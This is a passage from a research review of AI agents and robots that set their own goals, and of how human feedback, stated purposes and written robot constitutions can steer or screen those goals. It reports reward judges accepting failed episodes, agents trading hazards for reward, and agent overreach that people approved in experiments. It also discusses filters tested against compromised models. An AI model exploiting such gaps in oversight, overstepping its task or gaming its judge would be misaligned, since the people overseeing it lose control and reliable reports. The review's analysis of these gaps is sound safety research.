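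Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six larger models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in every run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs, and xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time. The agents had little except their own notes to work with, which probably encouraged the introspection. Even so, replacing one model with another could change an agent's goals considerably under the same instructions.

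*Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared how 176 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o would pass the time with ordinary household items. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of the people's ideas but at most 5% of the model's, which leaned towards music, writing and other mental pursuits. When another person was in the room, 58% of the human ideas involved more than one player, compared with 29% of the model's. Giving the model a profile of a real participant's values and thinking style didn't help, as its share of social activities was then 24%. Raters still found the model's ideas more novel and slightly more fun than the people's.

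Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested only goal selection in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Players of an alchemy game chose which of six potions to brew and tried to work out its recipe from the results. They had 144 free choices, then took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, including Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. The table gives averages. Entropy measures how evenly a player spread its choices, from 0 for always choosing the same potion to about 1.79 for choosing all six equally often.

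| Player | Entropy of choices | Repeated the previous goal | Correct during free choice | Correct on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly, so it looked competent until the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning to the first potion on the list, usually without working out how to make it. Telling models to act like the human participants made little difference. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step narrowed its choices further, to an entropy of 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like the participants, so not all language models are this narrow.

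Newer models in a richer world have behaved quite differently. The thirteen island agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, announced their goals in English and kept finding new ones, although their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues watched one spell out its name in cubes, build a heart in memory of its lost ring and lay out Orion and the Big Dipper on the ground. Another surrounded a monument with eight cubes and challenged itself to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Nearly all of these goals would make sense to a ten-year-old. But their runs differed widely, even though all thirteen agents had the same model, instructions and starting conditions. Eight reached the island's highest point, while one never set foot on a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures. Even a complete list of the goals from one run would be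 a poor guide to the next.

These studies support the claim that language keeps goals familiar, if "familiar" means common in the text a model learned from. Recipes, programming exercises, philosophy and constellations are all common there, though models apparently tend much less toward household chores. None of the studies aimed to measure how often a model proposes something harmful, and their small worlds offered few opportunities for harm, so the harmless goals in them are weak evidence of what a model would propose in a real kitchen.

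Systems meant for everyday computer work now start their own tasks too. By default, *GenericAgent* (2026) prompts itself every six minutes to consult its exploration procedure and, if no tasks are waiting, to plan new ones. Its designers set a firm limit on where its output can go, confining the files it generates to a temporary directory, but leave the choice of tasks to the model and its prompts.

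### When the words and the reward disagree

A readable goal helps people only if they can predict from it what the agent will do. A robot could meet the goal "tidy the counter" by putting the mug back in the cupboard or by sweeping everything into the bin. "Hide an object", one of the abstract actions that LMA3's relabeller could describe, might mean hiding a birthday present or somebody's car keys. A person reading either goal would probably imagine the harmless version and approve the goal.

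Removing bad goals by their wording is also difficult, because one behaviour can have many descriptions. LMA3's 9,000 descriptions include synonyms, so they represent fewer than 9,000 different behaviours. A family that deletes "grab the handbag" would also have to delete "pick up the handbag" and "take the bag off the chair".

You also can't tell from a sentence what the achievement function checks. IMAGINE's function receives the final scene and how it differs from the starting scene, so, like the position test for the mug, it doesn't check what happened in between. LMA3's judge reads the whole episode, but only as text, so it can't take into account anything the text leaves out.

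Learned functions also make mistakes, and IMAGINE's made more of them on unfamiliar goals. On recorded episodes, its F1 score was 0.98 for the goals that the partner described and 0.64 for the held-back ones. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. The agent is therefore least reliable at interpreting goals it invents itself, which people have had no chance to explain.

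When people checked the LMA3 judge's verdicts on 100 episodes, they found that it had accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The effect of these errors depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose the robot attempts a goal 100 times and succeeds five times. A judge with those error rates would accept about 4.6 of the five successes and 8.6 of the 95 failures. Roughly two-thirds of the episodes it accepted would then be failures, so the robot would learn mostly from behaviour that doesn't match the stated goal.

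LMA3 could make such an error permanent because, for each goal, it keeps only the shortest sequence of actions that has passed the checks. If a two-step sequence wrongly passes as "tidy the kitchen", it replaces the ten-step sequence that really worked, and the agent will not switch back to a longer one. The relabeller and the judge would both have to make the mistake, but they are the same language model with different prompts and may well make some of the same errors. A worked example in the relabeller's own prompt contains a small error of this kind. It gives step 84 for "cut a yellow potato", but the player had only picked up the potato by then and cut it at step 85. The agent stores actions up to the stated step, so a sequence with that label would end with an uncut potato.

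Designers can narrow the gap by writing goals as code, as in *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, where a language model writes reward functions that the agent can plausibly learn. The program then defines success exactly, but most families again cannot read it. Another option is to keep the sentences and check the judge, by watching recorded episodes and marking whether each one matches its description. This would catch errors that no one could find by reading a list of goals, but it takes far more time. People checked 100 episodes for LMA3, about one for every ninety goals it collected, so most of its goals went unexamined.

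## How can human feedback steer the goals an agent practises?

People who watch an agent's recorded episodes can check its judge, and they can also say which behaviour they prefer. The agent can then use their answers to decide what to practise. Most of the experiments come from skill discovery, where the agent picks a skill's code and then tries to produce the matching behaviour, so the code works much like a self-set goal.

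### Turning choices into a reward

Few people could put a number on how well a robot carried a mug, but most could watch two short recordings and say which they preferred. Preference learning turns such choices into a reward. A neural network scores every step of a recording, and the scores add up to a total, *R*. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, then predicts which recording a person will choose:

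*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*A) / (exp(*R*A) + exp(*R*B)).

If the totals are equal, the formula gives each recording a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, A's chance is 73%. After a person chooses, training adjusts the network to make that choice more probable. Choosing B here would change the network more than choosing A, because the formula gave B only a 27% chance. After enough comparisons, the network can score recordings that nobody has judged, and the agent can use those scores as a reward.

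The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore rank behaviours without showing whether any of them is acceptable. Suppose the kitchen robot shows the family one recording in which it empties the handbag and another in which it breaks the wine glass. Whichever they choose, its score rises relative to the other, even if they object to both. A designer who wants to set a limit on acceptable behaviour needs information other than these comparisons.

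### Using comparisons only to explore

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) present HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), a method in which people supply the final goal and the agent sets its own intermediate goals. HuGE does not use human feedback to train the policy.

Suppose the final goal is "mug on the top shelf". The robot keeps a record of every state it has reached, and now and then it shows someone two of them and asks which is closer to the goal. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the answers into an estimated distance *d* from each state to the goal. The robot then picks a past state *b* as its next intermediate goal with probability

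*P*(*b*) = exp(−*k* *d*(*b*)) / Σ exp(−*k* *d*(*b*′)),

where the sum covers every state in the record and *k* sets how heavily the robot relies on the estimates. It returns to the chosen state, moves at random for a while and adds the results to its record.

The policy learns from this record by hindsight relabelling, which doesn't use people's answers. A wrong answer can therefore send the robot to explore from an unpromising state, but it can't make the policy learn something false about how to reach a state. Torne and colleagues call the policy unbiased for this reason. In their simulations, noisier answers slowed learning but didn't prevent it. By contrast, an agent that directly maximised a reward learned from noisy comparisons could get stuck on behaviour that the reward wrongly favoured.

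Because HuGE tolerates mistakes, untrained people can help. In one test, 109 people in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a robot in a simulated kitchen. They took less than two minutes on average to complete the suggested batch of 30. The robot learned better from their comparisons than from computer-generated answers or from 1,670 comparisons by four people, though the larger number of comparisons might explain the second result. HuGE also worked on a physical robot. After learning from five demonstrations, the robot practised picking up and placing an object for 20 hours, with only about 130 comparisons from people.

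The same design means that HuGE cannot forbid a goal. If three past states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, and *k* is 1, the robot picks them 71%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. A state's probability never reaches zero, however far from the goal people judge it to be, and relabelling teaches the policy to return to every state in the record. People are also asked only which state is closer to the goal. If the goal is a clear counter, they would correctly judge a counter with the wine glass in pieces on the floor to be closer than one with the glass still on it.

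### Keeping skills inside a preferred region

*Controlled Diversity with Preference*, or CDP, gives people's choices more authority. Hussonnois and colleagues use comparisons to learn a reward for each state, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and let the agent look for skills only in the region

*Ŝ* = {*s* : *r̂*(*s*) ≥ *β*},

where *r̂*(*s*) is the rescaled reward for state *s* and *β* is a threshold that the designer picks. While exploring, the agent earns more for states that people seem to like, for states it has rarely visited, and for keeping its skills distinct within the region. It redraws the region whenever new comparisons arrive. Finally, it divides the region among its skills and trains each skill to reach its own part.

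In a simulated room where the preferred spot was the top right corner, a low threshold *β* allowed skills that ended far from the corner, and a high *β* kept them near it. In another test, the preferred behaviour for a simulated running body was moving backwards. Its skills had the widest range of speeds when *β* was 0.5, and higher or lower values narrowed the range. A computer program supplied the preferences in these tests.

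A threshold comes closer to a restriction than anything in HuGE, but a rescaled score doesn't measure whether a state is acceptable. If the scale runs from the worst state to the best, the best state always passes the threshold, even when the family would reject everything the robot has done so far.

The comparisons can also influence how the agent represents its skills. The running body's raw state is a long list of joint positions and speeds, and skills that differed in those numbers looked to a person like much the same static pose. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore had the agent vary its skills in the features the preference network had learned. The agent then ran backwards at a range of speeds, about as well as when the designers told it to vary its velocity.

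CDP's weakness is the route the agent takes to the permitted region. When Hussonnois and colleagues tested it again in 2025, in a round room with four hazardous areas, the agent found a variety of safe destinations but reached some of them by unwanted routes. The cause is the reward in the last stage of training, log *q*(*s* | *z*), where *q* is the probability of finding the agent in state *s* if it is carrying out skill *z*. This reward is high near the skill's destination and low elsewhere, and it has no term for human preference. The agent therefore gets about the same reward at a hazardous spot as at a harmless one the same distance from the destination, and cutting across the hazard gets it to the high rewards sooner.

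### Rewarding the whole route

To deal with this, Hussonnois and colleagues developed Human-aligned Skill Discovery, or HaSD, which keeps human preference in the reward at every step:

*r* = *α* *r*human + *r*diversity.

The first term comes from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, so it can penalise a bad route even when the destination is good. The second is (*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)) · *z*, where *φ* turns each state into a short list of numbers and the skill's code *z* acts as a direction. This reward is larger the further the agent moves in the direction of its code. The weight *α* sets how much people's preferences matter relative to variety.

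Because the two terms are added, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. In the main experiments *α* was 0.2, so if a short cut through a hazard lowers the human term by 1, the sum falls by 0.2. If the short cut also raises the diversity term by 0.3, the sum still rises by 0.1 overall. HaSD therefore shapes what the agent practises without restricting it.

The human term is also missing at first. The agent's early random movements give people little to compare, so *α* stayed at zero for the first 30,000 of a million steps in the simple room and the first 150,000 steps for the more complex simulated robots. A robot learning in a real kitchen would therefore lack the human term when it is clumsiest.

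The researchers then tested whether the finished skills were useful. They trained a controller to reach random destinations in the room by switching between them. The controller received no information about the hazards during this test, so any tendency to avoid them had to come from the skills. Cost measures how much the agent ran into the hazards. A program again supplied the comparisons.

| Method | Source of human preferences | Destinations reached | Average cost |
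|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| HaSD | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| SMERL | The true reward | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD builds on the skill-discovery method LSD, so the first two rows show the effect of adding feedback. Feedback cut the cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. SMERL learns to score well on a reward before it varies its behaviour. With learned preferences, it was the safest of the five, but it covered less of the room and missed nearly a third of its destinations. Which result is better depends on how dangerous the hazard is. A family might accept HaSD's remaining cost for a wet floor but not for a hot stove.

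Feedback can also steer an agent towards a preferred behaviour. In another simulation, that behaviour was pushing a box as far as possible. With all five types of robot, HaSD moved the box to more parts of the room than LSD, which rewards varied movement of any kind without favouring movement of the box.

People may not know in advance how much variety they want to give up, so in a version called *α*-HaSD, the agent practises with five values of *α* between 0 and 1, and the user chooses one later. The agent can still do what the feedback discouraged, since it crosses the hazards much as LSD does when the user sets *α* to 0. Hussonnois and colleagues also warn against negative values, which lead the agent to discover skills that people dislike.

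The benefit depends on having enough comparisons. With 40, HaSD scored about as poorly on people's preferences as LSD, which had no feedback. In the only test with real people, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, using still pictures of the agent's path. A reward network trained on these comparisons then supplied the feedback during the agent's training, so no one responded live to what the agent discovered. The resulting skills were nearly as good as those learned from program-generated preferences, but the raters knew the task thoroughly and were judging dots moving around a room.

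### Labels instead of comparisons

Comparisons are awkward when an agent should learn several kinds of behaviour, because there may be no sensible answer to whether wiping the counter is better than peeling a potato. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes a method called SRSD that uses labels instead. A person watches one recording and either picks a category, such as "cleaning", or marks it "irrelevant".

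A network learns to predict these labels. Each skill is assigned a category so that the skills don't all drift towards the easiest one. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that category. A skill assigned to cleaning gets −4.6 if the network gives cleaning a 1% probability, and close to 0 if the probability is near 100%. The agent adds this reward to those for exploration and diversity, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 as labels come in. An "irrelevant" label is the closest that any of the four methods comes to a veto, but it works through a penalty that other rewards can offset.

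The paper also has a proposition about how much people's answers reveal. Let |*C*| be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let *p* be the chance that a random recording is irrelevant. The proof assumes that the relevant categories are equally common. A label tells the agent something about a relevant category whenever the recording belongs to one, which has probability

1 − *p*.

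With comparisons, the researchers suppose that the agent first picks one category and then asks which of two recordings is the better example. The answer is informative only if the first recording belongs to that category and the second does not. The probability of that is

(1 − *p*)/(|*C*| − 1) × [1 − (1 − *p*)/(|*C*| − 1)].

If half of all recordings are irrelevant and there are four relevant categories, a label is informative 50% of the time and a comparison 11% of the time. With sixteen relevant categories, a label is still informative 50% of the time, but a comparison is informative only 3% of the time.

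This is a good reason to prefer labels when the aim is to teach many kinds of behaviour. It is a weaker reason when the aim is to keep an agent away from bad behaviour, because under the proposition every "irrelevant" answer is uninformative. Those answers may be the most valuable ones a family gives if it wants the robot to leave the handbag alone.

The experiments mostly support the proposition. In a simulated room divided into target sectors, HaSD's skills began to miss some sectors once there were four, while SRSD's covered up to sixteen fairly evenly. The researchers also tested four simulated bodies on tasks such as running and flipping, using 1,400 program-generated labels. On a randomly chosen task, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods, though its lead over HaSD was uncertain when the skills had no further training on the task. With only 40 labels, SRSD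 still did better than a method without feedback, something HaSD had not done in its own test.

In a test with real people, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked much like those learned from the program's labels. Yet the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted a path that ended just outside the target sector, while the program rejected it. Such leniency is harmless in an empty room, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from programs that apply their rule more strictly than a person would.

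Behaviour labelled "relevant" can still be unsafe. None of the categories for the simulated bodies included a safety condition, and a robot can clean a counter roughly or gently. A labeller could mark rough cleaning as irrelevant, but the network would then have to learn to distinguish two very similar kinds of recording.

### Asking before the agent starts

All four methods learn from behaviour that has already happened. People can judge a goal earlier if the agent proposes it and waits for an answer. Developers have tried this with "proactive" digital assistants, which suggest tasks nobody asked for. An early example, *Proactive Agent* (2024), used written descriptions of a user's activities and of the agent's proposals. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that neither the user nor the agent in that system could take any action, so it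 could not track the consequences of a proposal.

Nathani and colleagues built a simulated phone to fill this gap. The assistant starts with read-only access. It might notice a half-written shopping list and a message from a flatmate about soap, and offer to add soap to the list. If the user accepts, the assistant gains full access to every app in the scenario and works alone until it finishes or finds the task impossible. If the user declines, it goes back to watching. This restricts the goals the assistant can adopt, because it cannot start a task until the user agrees to it.

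The researchers tested seven language models in 143 scenarios, with another language model playing a user who had instructions to be strict. Acceptance varied a great deal:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
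| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

The simulated user rejected only 6% of Gemma's proposals. It ignored 75% of them to look for more information first. Gemma mostly made its proposals too early, for example before the user had read the email that a suggestion was about. An agent that learns from these responses should distinguish "not yet" from "no", or it will abandon goals that people would have welcomed later.

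Studies with real people are consistent with this, although they record whether someone opened a suggestion, not whether they approved of it. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five working days while an assistant offered to improve their code. The programmers opened 52% of the 155 suggestions that arrived just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They opened 31% of the suggestions that followed an AI edit they had just turned down, and dismissed 62%. In earlier interviews, programmers said they often rejected a suggestion because they were moving on to another task, not because they disapproved of it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers opened 459 of 1,100 suggestions and tended to ignore the rest when they already knew what to write next.

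People often neither clearly accept nor clearly reject what an agent proposes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 occasions in real chat logs when an assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly agreed in 7% of cases, carried on in a way that advanced the plan without explicitly agreeing in 41%, and neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it in 24%. An agent would rarely start anything if it waited for explicit agreement, but it would take on many goals nobody had considered if it treated silence as consent.

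Explicit approval isn't always reliable either. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one allowed 40% of those that overstepped its task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that coding agents confirm the goal and its scope before they begin, as well as asking about single actions. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies, that people look less closely as the number of requests grows. If a kitchen robot asked a family to approve 200 goals a day, and each approval took ten seconds, the family would spend over half an hour a day on approvals.

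### When people disagree

People in a household will have different preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study raters who want different things but share the same safety rules. They describe each rater's reward as a personal part plus a shared part that subtracts a large penalty for anything unsafe. If the penalty outweighs every personal preference, all the raters prefer any safe recording to any unsafe one. A single reward learned from unlimited comparisons will then also rank every safe recording above every unsafe one.

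Personal preferences don't always average out. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. When there are only two behaviours to rank, any share over half is enough. Suppose one parent, who cares mostly about cooking, answers nearly all of the robot's questions. The learned reward will keep the family's shared rule about the stove, provided everyone feels strongly enough about it, but it will also rank cooking above what the rest of the family wanted.

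In simulations where one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, agents that added the learned reward to a new task's reward did worse on tasks the majority had not favoured. The results also depended heavily on the weight given to each reward. HaSD adds its two rewards in a similar way, so it may well have the same problem.

Lin and Brown instead learn a separate set of behaviours for each kind of rater, then have a controller choose among them using only the new task's reward. The controller can act only through behaviours that some group of raters preferred, so this limits the agent more firmly than a sum does. In six simulated environments with balanced feedback, the method kept safety costs at 2–3% of those of an agent that pursued the task reward alone. Uneven feedback barely changed the results, but randomly flipping some of the raters' answers made safety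 worse while hardly affecting task performance. A family might therefore not notice that bad feedback had made their robot less careful, because it would still cook as well as before.

### What people never get to judge

How long people take to give feedback depends on what they have to look at. In the studies of HuGE, HaSD and SRSD, they needed about two and a half to four seconds per answer, but for HaSD and SRSD they were looking at still pictures of a path, which they could take in at a glance. Comparing two 25-second videos from a kitchen means watching for 50 seconds, so 1,400 such comparisons would take more than 19 hours.

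HuGE needed half as many answers from people as a method in which they chose the intermediate states directly, because its network could apply earlier answers to new states. Torne and colleagues also found that asking less often reduced the number of answers needed but lengthened the agent's practice. Extra practice matters little in a simulator, but on a physical robot it takes hours and wears out parts, so it may be better to ask people more often.

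People see very little of what the agent does, however designers strike that balance. In SRSD's tests with simulated bodies, 1,400 labels for recordings of 25 steps each covered at most 35,000 of the two million training steps, or less than 2%. The network estimated the rest. Its estimates are probably good for behaviour that resembles the labelled recordings, but it has little relevant data when the agent finds something new, which is when a family would most want to be asked.

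People can easily miss rare behaviour. If the kitchen robot opens the handbag in one recording out of 10,000, then 1,400 comparisons of randomly chosen recordings have only a 24% chance of including it. Choosing recordings more cleverly doesn't necessarily help. SRSD sets aside recordings that its network predicts are irrelevant, because people would otherwise spend most of their time on them. For one of the simulated bodies, only 2% of randomly chosen recordings showed a relevant behaviour. The filter raised the share to more than half for every body, but it also means that people see fewer examples of what the agent does outside the approved categories.

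Recordings leave things out as well. A picture of a path doesn't show how hard the robot pressed, and a camera pointed at the counter won't show a glass rolling off the far end. People also can't mark down a bad behaviour until it occurs, so the robot has to break one heirloom before their feedback can teach it not to break another.

Proposals avoid that last problem, but only for goals the agent announces. Hindsight relabelling also turns outcomes the agent reached by accident into goals, and the family would still have no say over those.

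## Can a stated purpose or a set of values screen the goals an agent generates?

A family that cannot watch everything its robot does could write down once what it wants and have a program compare each new goal with that statement. The statement might be a purpose, such as help with cooking, or a set of rules that every goal must respect whatever the robot is for. Unlike feedback on recorded behaviour, either can influence the robot before it tries anything.

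### From a family's purpose to a robot's goals

Baldassarre and colleagues designed their purpose framework to keep open-ended robots useful and safe while leaving them free to invent goals. The framework starts with the human purpose, which is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever the setting. The robot also has its own desires, which likewise apply in any setting. These include needs, which designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged and not injuring people, and missions, which the robot learns from instructions, demonstrations or examples. Goals come last, and each is specific to one setting.

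Suppose the family wants a kitchen that is always ready for cooking. The robot turns this purpose into a mission, which in this kitchen produces goals such as "knife in the drawer" and "counter clear". In a holiday flat where the knives hang on the wall, the same mission should produce a different goal for the knife. If designers used a fixed list of goals instead, they would have to write a new list for each kitchen.

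Baldassarre and colleagues call the condition for success triangular alignment. In simplified notation, let *s* be a state of the kitchen. A person perceives it and describes it in the terms that matter for the purpose, which gives *h*(*s*). The robot's sensors and software produce another description, *r*(*s*). If *P* is the set of descriptions that satisfy the person's purpose and *M* is the set that satisfies the robot's mission, each picks out a set of states:

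*S*person = {*s* : *h*(*s*) ∈ *P*}

*S*robot = {*s* : *r*(*s*) ∈ *M*}

The person and the robot are aligned on that purpose when the two sets are the same.

Suppose the purpose is "clean mugs on the shelf". The family counts a mug as clean if it has no stains and no soap film. The robot has learned the same rule, but its camera cannot detect soap, so *S*robot includes soapy mugs that *S*person excludes. Asking the robot what "clean" means would not reveal the problem.

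The framework divides alignment into smaller problems, one of which is matching the robot's desires to human purposes. Designers can build a desire in, but they may specify it badly. A user can state a mission in words, which are often ambiguous, or let the robot infer it from approved examples, which takes time and may mislead the robot. If the family approves five tidy counters and the mug happens to be on the left in all of them, the robot may learn that the mug belongs on the left.

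Another problem is grounding, which means turning an abstract purpose into goals for the room the robot is in. The robot has to recognise the objects, work out which ones the purpose concerns and generate states that would satisfy it. It also needs to know how many of those states to master. For a family that wants a clear counter, any one such state is enough. In open-ended learning, the user often wants the robot to master every state that fits the purpose, because specific requests will come later. Baldassarre and colleagues score a robot in this case by its average competence across all those states.

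With that score, it matters exactly which arrangements the purpose includes. Suppose "anything with potatoes" covers 100 arrangements, and five of them are unwelcome, such as a potato balanced on the wine glass. A robot that has mastered only the other 95 scores 95%. To reach 100%, it has to learn the unwelcome ones too, unless the family thought to exclude them.

Arbitration settles what the robot does when its purposes compete. Designers can rank the purposes, so that safety always comes first, or they can add them up:

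*U* = Σ *π*ᵢ*u*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ measures how well a situation serves purpose *i* and *π*ᵢ is that purpose's priority. Baldassarre and colleagues give an invented example of a robot whose mission is to visit a person during the day. The mission has priority 10 and the need to recharge has priority 2, so the robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power. At night, it disturbs the person's sleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. Under the original priorities, recharging had to be more than five times as useful as a visit before the robot would choose it. Now two and a half times is enough.

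Adding purposes together allows the same kind of bad trade as HaSD's sum of rewards. If practising with the wine glass scores 0.5 on a cooking mission with priority 10, it adds 5 to the total. Breaking the glass scores −1 on a purpose with priority 2, so it subtracts only 2. Ranking safety first would prevent this trade, provided the robot recognised the danger to the glass.

The framework includes proofs of the conditions under which alignment holds, but a family would struggle to check those conditions because nobody has listed the members of *S*person.

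### A test with three cubes

Emilio Cartoni, Gianluca Cioccolini and Gianluca Baldassarre tested part of the framework in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*. They simulated a robot arm at a table with a red cube, a green cube, a blue cube and two boxes. The user gave the robot a spoken purpose, either "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same instruction for green ones. Software turned the speech into text, a vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model picked out the ones relevant to the purpose.

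The robot then learned much as LEXA, an earlier open-ended learning system, does. One part of LEXA explores by seeking situations in which several learned predictors give different predictions of what will happen next. Another part, a goal-conditioned policy, practises recreating scenes from the robot's stored camera images. Cartoni and colleagues changed the exploring part. They started the arm near a relevant object and gave equal weight to three rewards: one for differences between the predictions, one for having the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and one for raising such an object by at least 5 centimetres.

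The test had 24 goals, each given as an image. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight picking one up and placing it in the correct box. The cube goals were split evenly between green and blue, so half matched the purpose. The researchers compared their robot with LEXA and with their own reconstruction of ALAN, a successor to LEXA that starts near objects and looks for ways to change its surroundings.

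The robot with a purpose did much better than both on goals involving the relevant cube. It learned to pick the cube up and put it in a box, which the other systems had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube and about as well as LEXA on postures. The added rewards covered only approaching and lifting, but the robot also got better at pushing and placing, which suggests that time spent with an object helps a robot learn other things to do with it.

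This evidence is encouraging but limited. LEXA had nine training runs and every other condition had three. The reconstructed ALAN also started near objects, so the starting position alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but a reward for lifting a cube gives an agent a large advantage on a test of picking it up. The language model's task was also easy, since the user named the colour. Identifying which objects in a kitchen matter for a relaxed family dinner would be a better test of its judgment.

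Even if the robot judged relevance perfectly, that would not settle what it is allowed to do. If the family wants help with cooking, the knife and the stove are relevant, but they are also among the most dangerous things in the room. The lifting reward would give the robot a point for raising the knife even if a child were standing next to it. If the family wanted help with the shopping instead, the handbag could also be relevant because of the receipts in it.

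Nothing in this system rejects a goal. The purpose affects which images build up in the robot's memory, and the policy can practise any of them. If the arm knocks the red cube off the table on its way to the blue one, that scene can become a goal too.

### Written principles

To reject goals, a system needs a statement of what is unacceptable and a way to apply it. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of Google DeepMind robots that proposed their own tasks under a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. Some of the rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others discourage tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, or tasks the robot physically cannot do, such as those that need two arms. An optional last rule passes on a person's command, which could also state a purpose.

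A robot drives up to a surface with objects on it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, describes the scene and names five objects, such as soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A language model reads the description together with the constitution and proposes several tasks. Because these proposals may break the rules, a language model checks each one against the constitution again. It either assigns the task to one of the methods of controlling the robot or gives a reason for rejecting it. The robot picks at random from the tasks that pass. This second check is a value filter, although it also removes harmless tasks that the robot cannot do.

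Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. One person typically supervised three to five robots. Ahn and colleagues used conventional robot safety controls as well as the constitution, because even a well-prompted language model is not guaranteed to be safe.

Such broad rules suit robots tidying an office but would make it hard for the kitchen robot to learn to cook, because the knife is sharp and the kettle is electrical. The language model also cannot take into account anything missing from the description it receives, such as a wine glass behind the mug.

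More specific rules require more information about the situation. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, note that picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table. Their checker therefore receives the rules, the proposed instruction, an image and a description of the robot's role. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The checker reported a violation, cited the rule and suggested turning the stove off first.

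The dishcloth and the stove are safe separately but dangerous together, and information about the situation could help here. A filter that can detect a hot ring can reject "put the dishcloth on the stove" while the ring is hot and allow it once the ring has cooled. But it has to check the goal just before the robot acts. LMA3 collected goals and returned to them over thousands of episodes, and a goal that was harmless when first stored may be dangerous when the selector picks it again. The AutoRT robots largely avoid this problem because they propose tasks for the scene in front of them and then try one.

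Sermanet and colleagues also had AI models write constitutions based on imagined accidents. A model looks at an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera and suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. A later step amends the rules to add nuance, which for one constitution raised agreement with people's judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions and models without one.

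A very short constitution leaves most of the decision to the model that reads it, so it works only if that model already has good judgment. Longer and more prescriptive constitutions worked better when the researchers tested them with an adversarial or compromised model.

### Five bad goals in ten thousand

The 84.3% figure comes from models available in early 2025, which judged benchmark instructions rather than goals an agent had set for itself. Newer models may well do better. But a family could not predict how many bad goals to expect even from a current figure, because that number depends on how common bad proposals are and which kind of mistake the filter makes. If 1% of proposals were unacceptable, a filter that approved everything would agree with people 99% of the time.

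Suppose the kitchen robot makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are unacceptable. Its filter catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest:

| | Acceptable goals | Unacceptable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 9,900 | 100 |
| Rejected | 198 | 95 |
| Accepted | 9,702 | 5 |

The five bad goals make up about 0.05% of those accepted. If the robot practises 200 goals a day and chooses them at random, as in AutoRT, it will practise a bad one about once every ten days.

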